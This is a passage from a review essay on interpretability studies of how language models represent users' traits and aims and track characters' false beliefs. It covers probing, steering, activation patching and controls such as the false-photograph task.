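It doesn't answer Viégas's question. If the direction represents talk of expensive things rather than a wealthy user, pushing the activations that way would still raise the prices. The mediation analysis has the same gap, because the word "Rolls-Royce" could change the activations, which could then change the prices, without the model attributing wealth to anyone. The match between the effects of steering and of stating the trait is harder to explain this way, because a user can state her social class without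 mentioning luxury goods. But steering and stating the trait might just bring up the same associations.

A request about two people could distinguish these explanations. For example, a user might ask for one restaurant for herself and another for a neighbour with little money. Steering a representation of the user's wealth should change only the first suggestion, while steering the model toward talk of luxury should change both.

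The direction that reads a property best is not necessarily the one that steers it best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for reading and steering truthfulness and sentiment in three open models. They held the side effects on unrelated text constant, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering direction was closer than the best probing direction to the difference between the average activations of the two groups of examples. A good probe gives less weight to activations that vary for other reasons, which helps it read the property but doesn't make it better at changing the reply. A probe's direction may therefore steer poorly even if the model uses the property.

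### Traits that users only hint at

Training a probe on one kind of clue and testing it on another is a good way to address the wording problem. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each message also mentioned someone with different traits, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so that a probe couldn't succeed by spotting the word "rich". They then tested the probes on users who gave only a name, a job or something they liked.

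For Magistral, a French model, the gender probe ranked users with typically female first names above those with typically male ones 98.9% of the time. The probes' readings for occupations also correlated with US employment statistics. In the three larger models, the correlation between the gender reading and the share of women in an occupation ranged from 0.79 to 0.87. The correlation between the class reading and hourly wages was weaker, from 0.40 to 0.70.

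Shared wording is a poor explanation here, because a word counter trained on "I'm a woman" learns nothing about nurses. An association between nursing and women is a better explanation. Older systems that represented each word by a fixed list of numbers, whatever the context, also linked occupations with gender, even though they had no user to represent. Mentioning a neighbour in the training messages is a useful precaution, and testers could do the same with the indirect clues. A probe that reads the user's gender should respond differently to "I'm a nurse" and "my neighbour is a nurse".

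When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered the models by pushing activations along the race direction, the models' guesses about where the user's parents came from changed from Nigeria to France, or from France to Nigeria. The researchers also found stereotyped career advice in GPT-5, but outsiders can't examine its activations, so that result doesn't show that the same representation produced the advice.

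### Reading what the model assumes

All of these probes are trained on the user's real or intended traits. But the model can be wrong about the user, and a probe trained on those traits may then miss what the model has assumed. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues address this with what they call revealed beliefs. They ask the model a question whose answer depends on the trait, then infer the model's assumption from its answer. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that she lives in Japan.

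They used such answers to train a decoder, a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about the user. They trained it on 74 traits and held out others, including gender, for testing. The training set for Llama 3.1 70B had about 109,000 examples, each with an instruction that reveals a trait and a question that calls for it. They kept an example only if the model's answer fitted the trait.

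The hardest test used real people's conversations with chatbots. The decoder identified a user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on users' real gender. This pattern is encouraging because a decoder that reads the model's assumptions should match them more often than it matches the facts. But a decoder that always gave the most common assumption might also score well, so the 73% should be compared with that baseline. The test also covers only one trait in one model, because the researchers couldn't find neutral questions for the others. For instance, when asked for a story about the user, Llama almost always made the main character female.

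A decoder that is itself a language model is an extremely flexible probe, so it might recover the user's words from the activations and work out her gender on its own. The best evidence against this comes from experiments that changed the activations but not the text. The decoder predicted how some of these edits would change the model's behaviour, although it had never been trained on such edits. A decoder that only recovered the original words would have missed the change. However, decoding from a single middle layer was often not enough for steering, and reliable control required all layers. A follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), trained decoders to predict a model's behaviour directly.

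### What the user wants from a reply

Representing a user's traits is still far from tracking her mental states. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, July 2026) comes closer because it concerns what the user wants at that moment. In the study, a user shares something she has made and wants either recognition or criticism. Both kinds of user finish with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before differs. One user says that she doesn't usually share what she makes but is proud of this, and the other asks the model to be blunt about the flaws.

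Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening and combined them with 60 objects to make 120 messages. The probe used the activations of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, from just before the reply. In each round, it trained on seven pairs of openings and was tested on the eighth, so it had never seen the test phrasing. A classifier that used only the wording scored 0.48 under the same conditions, no better than guessing. The probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. With shuffled labels, the best score at these layers was 0.61.

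The rise across layers fits the idea that the model infers the aim as it processes the text. In another version, where the wording did reveal the aim, the probe was already perfect at layer 6. Kwon then tried several harder versions.

| What separates the two kinds of user | Wording only | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| One asks for criticism, the other only shares | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| One asks for criticism, the other asks for praise without notes | 0.69 | 0.90–1.00 |
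| The aim is only implied (a present for her mother, or a piece for her portfolio) | 0.65 | 0.87–0.95 |
| She wants support or help with a problem, and the aim is only implied | 0.57 | 0.71–0.86 |

The second version rules out the possibility that the probe detects only whether the user has made a request. In the third, a birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon also varied warmth separately from the aim. A probe trained on warm messages and tested on neutral ones was right 63% to 83% of the time. That is above chance but well below the main reported accuracy, so warmth probably accounts for part of the result.

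A word counter is also a weak baseline when the phrasings are new. "Be blunt" and "tell me what's wrong with it" share no important words but mean much the same, and a classifier based on sentence meaning might sort them well. The main result therefore shows that the model understands requests for criticism in different wordings. The versions with implied aims are better evidence that the model makes inferences about the user, although their scores are lower.

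### From representation to reply

When a user wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B respected that wish in only 65% of its replies and offered unrequested feedback in the rest. Kwon then added the probe's direction to the activations at layer 30. Adding it at half strength raised the share of replies that respected the wish to 82%, and adding it at full strength raised it to 98%. Three raters, including Kwon, judged a sample of replies without knowing which were steered. By their majority verdict, the share rose from 71% to 100%.

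The unsteered replies did depend on the user's aim, so Kwon's description of the aim as represented but "discarded" is too strong. On the two smaller Qwen models, users who asked for criticism got feedback 77% and 80% of the time, while those who wanted recognition got it 35% and 40% of the time. Steering also adds an influence that wasn't there before, so it shows that the direction can change the reply but not that the model wasn't already using its own representation. Removing the direction would test more directly whether the model normally uses it. If it does, its replies to the two kinds of user should become more alike.

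On the same two models, the push also reduced the share of users wanting criticism who got feedback, to 7% and 12%. This could happen because the direction just suppresses feedback, or because it represents the user's aim and the push makes the model treat everyone as wanting recognition. Kwon argues for the second explanation because the direction has little in common with the one that best separates replies with and without feedback.

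Another check is to compare the probe's direction with random ones. Kwon counted how many more of 24 replies offered feedback when the model was steered one way along a direction than when it was steered the other way. The probe's direction made a difference of 14 replies on Qwen2.5-3B and 16 on the 7-billion-parameter version, in each case only one more than the best of 48 random directions.

The 98% applies to the first 40 tokens of a reply. When Kwon let the small model write 100 tokens, it often acknowledged the work and then went back to giving feedback. Feedback appeared in 17 of 24 steered replies at that length, compared with 3 of 24 at 40 tokens.

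The evidence is also limited in scope. The probe was perfect in all six models tested, which had between 3 and 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. But only three models had a clear gap between representation and reply. They respected the aim 57% to 65% of the time by default and 85% to 98% after steering. The other three already respected it 82% to 93% of the time. Most of the evidence concerns the contrast between recognition and criticism. For support and help, steering along random directions changed the replies as much as steering along the learned one.

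The users also never change their minds. Tracking mental states requires updating, so a better test would have a user ask for criticism, receive some, and then say she has heard enough and only wanted to show her work. The probe's output and the model's reply should both change then.

### How far the comparison with infants goes

Kwon's result resembles a puzzle about infants, who seemed to understand false belief, judging by where they looked, even though three-year-olds' answers did not show that understanding. In both cases, an indirect measure suggests an ability that does not show in the answers.

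But an infant's look is her own behaviour, and nobody trains it to match the right answer. A probe's output depends partly on the researcher, who trains the probe on labelled examples and chooses the layer. The probe can also pick up information that has no effect on what the model does. When an infant looks at the correct window, her behaviour needs explaining, even if it turns out that she looked there because that was where the ball was last.

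Children and the model may also give wrong answers for different reasons. On the early-understanding account, three-year-olds fail because the question is too demanding for them. Qwen2.5-3B did not have this difficulty, since a plain instruction about what the user wanted raised its score from 65% to 93%. Its errors seem to come more from a habit of offering help. When Kwon told it only to consider what the person was looking for, its score dropped to 45%, apparently because the instruction prompted it to offer even more help.

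Training can widen or narrow the gap between what probes can read inside a model and what the model answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Probes could distinguish German texts written by people from those written by AI, but the models couldn't do so in their answers, and the extra training made the answers worse on average. Simple word counts also separated the texts, so the probes show only that the information was available, not that the models had recognised it. The study also tested negated statements, such as a sentence saying that a city is *not* in a certain country. In every model, probes could read whether the statement was true, and here the training improved the answers of several models that had previously failed to use this information. A gap between probe and answer may therefore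 reflect how a company trained the assistant to respond, which has no counterpart in a child's development.

### Controls for a probe that reads beliefs

None of these studies probes for what a user believes about a fact that has changed. The file-change test could provide examples for such a probe. The user always ends with the same request to send the budget to Priya, but believes the travel figure is 12,000 in some versions and 15,000 in others. Showing that a probe detects the user's belief would require at least these controls.

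| Control | In the budget test | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Wording-only classifier | Train it on the same conversations, and vary the times so that none goes with one belief | Words that give the answer away |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the two beliefs at random and train the probe again | Lucky fits, which are easy with thousands of activations and few conversations |
| Held-out phrasings | Train on users who watched the edits, and test on users who heard about them from Omar | A probe that has learned particular expressions |
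| Crossed traits, style and facts | Pair each belief with both current figures, with experts and beginners, and with formal and casual writing | A probe that reads the file or the user's style instead of her belief |
| Causal intervention | Shift the activations towards the other belief, and compare with random shifts of the same size | Information that the model doesn't use |

Testing probes on held-out phrasings matters even for simple traits. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) finds that probes for a writer's language level don't carry over well to collections of essays they weren't trained on. The control for style must include both experts who write like beginners and beginners who use jargon.

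Researchers need to test the intervention with a prediction that applies only to the user's belief. When the user has watched Omar change the travel figure to 15,000, the assistant should send the budget without comment. If researchers shift the activations towards "she has 12,000 in mind", the assistant should start warning her about the change. In separate copies of the conversation, with the same shift, it should still answer 15,000 when asked what figure is in the file and when asked what figure Omar thinks is there. If all three responses changed, the researchers would have altered the model's record of the file and not its record of her belief.

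## Finding the mechanism that produces the answer

Shifting a model's activations can show that a representation affects its reply, but not which parts of the network produced that representation or what else those parts do. An assistant might use the same mechanism to notice that a user has an old budget figure in mind and that a laptop holds an old copy of the budget file. Whether the mechanism is shared matters for judging whether the model computes beliefs as people do, because people may have brain areas that specialise in thinking about minds. Researchers have begun to trace the mechanism using stories, where they know exactly what each character saw.

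### How activation patching works

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, has 1,920 heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers. Activation patching tests what a head contributes by copying its output from one run of the model into another.

The method needs a matched pair of stories, such as this one from Sahin and colleagues. Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. When she is out of sight, the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the matched story, she watches him move it before she drives on. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck. The researchers proceed as follows:

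1. They run the model on the story in which Alice sees the move, and save one head's output at the last token of the prompt.
2. They run it on the story in which she misses the move, and record its scores for "Elm" and "Juniper".
3. They repeat the second run with the saved output in place of the head's own, and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. They measure how far the scores have moved towards "Juniper".

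The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the log odds of the two words. Writing L for a logit, the head's effect is:

effect = [L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] with the patch − [L(Juniper) − L(Elm)] without the patch

If "Juniper" is 3 logits behind "Elm" without the patch and 1 behind with it, the effect is −1 − (−3) = 2. A head that plays no part has an effect of about 0. A large effect doesn't show whether the head carries the word "Juniper" or the information that Alice is up to date.

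### Reading and changing a character's belief

Earlier work had shown that models represent what characters believe. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. They trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B to predict whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor believed it.

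Many attention heads encoded the facts of the story. Accuracy on Noor's belief was no better than chance for most heads, but it was above 80% for a small group in the middle layers. Word counts alone couldn't produce this result, because each version of the story appears with both statements, and the correct label depends on the combination of story and statement.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the heads towards "true for Noor, false in fact". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions and fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. It answered both correctly in 58% of scenarios, up from 31%. Random pushes had almost no effect. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the model answered both questions correctly in only 38% of scenarios, up from 37%. The push seems mainly to have changed which answer DeepSeek tended to give.

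### The lookback mechanism

These experiments don't explain how a model finds the right belief when a story has several characters. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this in Llama-3-70B. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model appears to work in four steps:

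1. **Numbering.** In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for characters and objects carry ordering IDs, codes for which came first and which second. Bob is the first character and the bottle is the first object.
2. **Binding.** In layers 33 to 38, the token "beer" holds the IDs of Bob and the bottle, along with its own ID as the first drink.
3. **Finding the drink's ID.** The model copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle from the question to the last token. Attention matches them with the IDs stored at "beer" and brings back "first drink".
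4. **Finding the word.** Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "first drink" to fetch the word "beer".

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. These steps are like getting a book's shelf number from a library catalogue and then using it to find the book.

The best evidence comes from patching, in which researchers copy the last token's activations from one story into another. Suppose the model is reading a story where the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other story, which has new drinks and the characters in the opposite order, the right answer is "tea", the first drink. When the researchers copied activations from the tea story after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, which is wrong in both stories. The copied activations must have encoded something like "the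 first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story.

Another lookback handles what characters can see. When the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model can answer with what he believes is in her cup instead of "unknown". Prakash and colleagues found a code for this at the added sentence in layers 10 to 23, and its effect at the question after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, they had to replace the activations in both places to change the answer, as expected if two copies of the code have to match. They suspect that the model uses the code to find Carla's information, but they can't confirm this with a story that has only two characters.

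The prompt stated the rules, including that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe. No one in these stories holds a false belief, since Bob either knows what is in the cup or doesn't. The researchers report the same mechanism in the stories that Zhu and colleagues used, some of which do involve false beliefs. But numbering, binding and lookup would work just as well for a question that doesn't involve beliefs, such as what is in Bob's bottle, and earlier studies had found ordering IDs in tasks without beliefs. The mechanism could therefore keep a record for each character without any part specific to minds.

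### Photographs that are out of date

Psychologists control for this with the false-photograph task, which Deborah Zaitchik described in 1990. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* gives an example by Aichhorn and colleagues. Julia photographs an ice cream van by a pond, the van moves to the market place, and the reader is asked where the van is in the picture. In the matching belief story, Julia sees the van heading for the lake but misses it turning off to the town hall. Both stories require the reader to keep an old location apart from a new one, but only the belief story is about what someone believes.

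Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported in 2003 that the right temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs. *Taking common ground into account* found the same difference on both sides of the brain, and in the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex. The contrast is now a standard way to locate the brain areas involved in theory of mind. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli*, for example, used it with 43 people.

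This suggests that people use something extra for beliefs, but the interpretation is disputed. According to *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT*, Perner and Leekam argued that part of the left junction responds to differences in perspective generally. A photograph is also an imperfect match for a false belief, because it shows the past correctly, while Julia's belief is wrong about the present. A sign pointing the wrong way is a closer match. Sahin and colleagues note that the right junction also responds less to such signs than to false beliefs, though they cite work that casts doubt on this difference.

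### The same heads for beliefs, photographs and code

Sahin and colleagues applied this control to language models in November 2026. In their photograph stories, someone takes a picture of the food truck before or after it moves. They also used short Python programs in which a copy of a list keeps its old values after the list changes, like the belief of someone who missed the change. The command `b = a.copy()` makes such a copy of list `a`, while `b = a` only gives the list a second name, so `b` changes when `a` does.

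One test of what each head carries used pairs of stories that have the same right answer but differ in whether Alice's information is out of date. In the first story, Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and misses its move to Juniper Lane. In the second, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and she watches it move to Elm Avenue. Alice thinks the truck is on Elm Avenue in both, so copying a head that carries only the word "Elm" from the second story into the first should change nothing. Copying a head that carries "Alice is up to date" should push the answer towards Juniper Lane. Other pairs swapped the streets but not whether Alice saw the move, so only the answer changed.

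In Qwen2.5-14B, the heads that carried information about whether the record was out of date were mostly in layers 29 to 35. The researchers call these divergence heads. The heads that carried the answer, called retrieval heads, were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When the record's status and the answer changed together, the pattern of effects correlated at 0.98 with the sum of the patterns from changing each separately. The correlation was 0.99 in Google's Gemma-2-27B.

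The researchers then compared the pattern of effects across all of Qwen's heads in the three tasks.

| Tasks compared | Correlation when the pairs change whether the record is out of date | Correlation when the pairs change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and photographs | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Beliefs and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photographs and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The pattern of head effects for beliefs was closer to the pattern for code than to the pattern for photographs. This is evidence against divergence heads specialising in minds, since that should have made the pattern for beliefs differ from both. However, most heads have almost no effect in any task, so a few dozen largely determine these correlations. Even a correlation of 0.90 leaves room for some heads that matter only for beliefs.

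Two tasks could also use the same heads for different signals. To test this, the researchers measured the average difference in the outputs of 22 divergence heads between out-of-date and up-to-date records. They then added this difference, called a direction, to the outputs of the same heads in another task. Directions from photographs shifted belief answers by 23.2 logits more than random directions did. The figure was 20.9 for directions from beliefs and 15.6 for directions from code. The table gives each shift as a share of the shift from the task's own directions.

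| Task being changed | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The result for beliefs is surprising because the researchers tested belief directions on the prompts they had derived them from, which should have given those directions an advantage. But the sharing is uneven. Beliefs and code depend on nearly the same heads, yet belief directions had only about a third of the effect on code that code directions had. The heads probably carry both a common signal and information specific to each task.

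### What the shared signal does

In all the stories, the out-of-date answer is the place mentioned first, so the divergence heads might just push the model towards whichever place comes first. The code tasks provide evidence against this. When the researchers matched the position of the answer in the two programs, copying the heads' outputs still changed the model's preference by nearly as much.

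Another experiment suggests that the signal is coarse. If only the first item in a list changes, a copy differs from the original as a whole but still agrees with it about the second item. The divergence heads' outputs reflected whether the list was a copy, but did not clearly show whether the item in question had changed. They also varied with the item's position in the text, so this is only a hint. If beliefs work the same way, the signal would mark everything Alice believes about a scene as out of date. A model relying on it should then make mistakes about a user who saw one edit to a budget but missed another. Such mistakes would be a signature limit derived from how the model works, which is what a test of tracking needs.

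The evidence that divergence heads direct the retrieval heads is weaker. The researchers shifted the activations just before the main retrieval heads along the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories. Those heads then attended more to the other location, but the answer seldom reversed, even though the shift was four times the average difference. The model switched to the old answer 31% of the time when the character knew about the change. When the character didn't know, it switched to the current answer only 5% of the time, and shifting the activations along control directions lowered its accuracy about as much.

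Both models date from 2024. The researchers patched heads in the code tasks and steered activations only in Qwen. However, the outputs of Gemma's divergence heads also reflected whether a list was a copy rather than whether the item in question had changed. The researchers used three story plots, each with a single change, and examined answers the models gave without written reasoning. They leave open whether the models also have computations specific to beliefs.

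### Beliefs and other alternatives to the facts

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports a similar conclusion, reached by a different method. In its test sentences, Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The researchers searched for small sets of directions whose values they could swap between runs to change the model's answer. The directions that stored the colour worked almost equally well for what Anna believed and for what was true. Other directions, which the researchers call a router, were active at the question and selected which of the two colours the model gave.

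In OLMo-2-7B, removing the router from ordinary runs reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions had little effect. This is stronger evidence than steering that the model normally uses the router.

In the companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) trained directions on one kind of alternative to the facts and tested them on others, including beliefs, hypotheticals, films and the past. On a scale where random directions score 0 and directions trained on the task itself score 1, transfer averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three small models. Beliefs were no more separate from hypotheticals than other kinds were, although directions trained on paintings transferred less well.

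However, the beliefs in that transfer test are stated outright, so the transfer shows only that models look up stated beliefs with general mechanisms. The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, was unreliable in the other paper at inferring a belief from what someone saw, because its answers depended on which event came last. The companion paper also tested inferred beliefs in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Directions that stored a belief inferred from what someone saw worked almost as well for the colour of a painting, which the model also had to infer. This suggests that the model stores inferred beliefs in a general format too, but it doesn't show how the model infers them.

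### Is a general mechanism still tracking?

One reading of these results is that models do track beliefs, using parts that also serve other tasks, just as people use the same addition for prices and distances. Tracking mental states requires a record of what each person believes, updated when that person's information changes, but the parts that keep this record can have other uses.

Sahin and colleagues also patched only the last token of the prompt. By then, the model has already inferred that Alice missed the move, or that the photographer took the picture too early. These inferences differ because only the one about Alice requires knowing how people come to know things. Any parts of the model specific to minds could operate at earlier tokens, where this experiment would miss them. The representation of who can see whom that Prakash and colleagues found may be one such part, though the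 model might represent what a security camera can see in the same way.

The other reading is that the false-belief task does not require a concept of mind. A system can answer correctly by tracking which version of the facts a record contains, whether the record belongs to Alice, a photograph or a list. This is a criticism of the test more than of the model, and it would also apply to a child who passed the same way. Psychologists already have a version of this dispute. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* contrasts the view that people have an innate system dedicated to mental states with the view that they reason about mental states using general abilities, such as memory and self-control, that also support other kinds of reasoning.

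Both readings can be right. The results so far are good evidence that a model can pass simple false-belief tests largely with general mechanisms, so passing them can't establish that it has a concept of mind. They are weaker evidence about whether it has one, because the stories in these tests hardly involve the ways beliefs differ from photographs. A belief changes when its owner hears news, and it combines with her wishes to affect what she does and says.

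### Experiments that could decide

The experiments below use those differences. The last column describes a model that only compares an old record with the present.

| Experiment | If the model tracks beliefs with general parts | If it only compares records |
|---|---|---|
| Alice watches the truck move, and a friend then wrongly tells her it has gone back. In a matched story, the friend says this beside an up-to-date photograph | The divergence signal appears for Alice but not for the photograph | The signal is the same in both stories |
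| Alice misses the move and Dana sees it. Researchers patch the sentence about what Alice saw | Only answers about Alice change | Answers about both women change |
| Researchers take a direction from questions about where Alice will go, and apply it when asking what she will tell a friend and whether the empty street will surprise her | All the answers change to fit one belief | Only answers about places change |

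Some weak evidence already exists on the last of these. When Zhu and colleagues applied directions from belief questions to questions about what a character would do next, Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40%.

Evidence for a mechanism specific to minds would have to come from parts of the model that matter only for beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for investigating how models work, reports "belief heads" in the Pythia and OLMo models. To show that these heads are specific to beliefs, researchers would need to disable them and find that the model gets worse at answering questions about beliefs but not about photographs, signs or code.

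Questions about nested beliefs, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, would be a harder test of the mechanism, because a signal that a record is out of date isn't enough alone to answer them. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied such questions in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B by blocking the models' attention to one paragraph at a time. Many wrong answers would have been right for a simpler question, such as where Amy thinks the cake is. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, the paragraph that settled the simpler question had the largest effect on the answer.

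That is what we would expect from a model that keeps a record for Amy but not for Amy's view of Ben. People who couldn't reread the stories got only 32% of two-level questions and 7% of four-level questions right, so this result isn't evidence that the model lacks a concept of mind. Many published questions are also easier than they look. You et al. found that only 2.5% of the four-level questions in Hi-ToM depend on a different event at each level.

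For an assistant, the most useful experiment would test whether the signal for characters' beliefs also applies to the user. Researchers could repeat the intervention on the budget conversation, using a direction taken from stories about Alice. If the assistant represents its user's beliefs the way it represents Alice's, the push should make it warn a user who watched Omar's edit, without changing its answer about the file. The reverse push should stop it from warning a user who missed the edit.

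If nothing changed, the assistant might use a different mechanism for the person it is talking to, or it might represent her belief without letting it affect the reply. Asking the assistant directly what figure she has in mind, while applying the same push, would help separate these explanations. If the push changed that answer but not the warning, the assistant would be representing her belief without using it in the warning.
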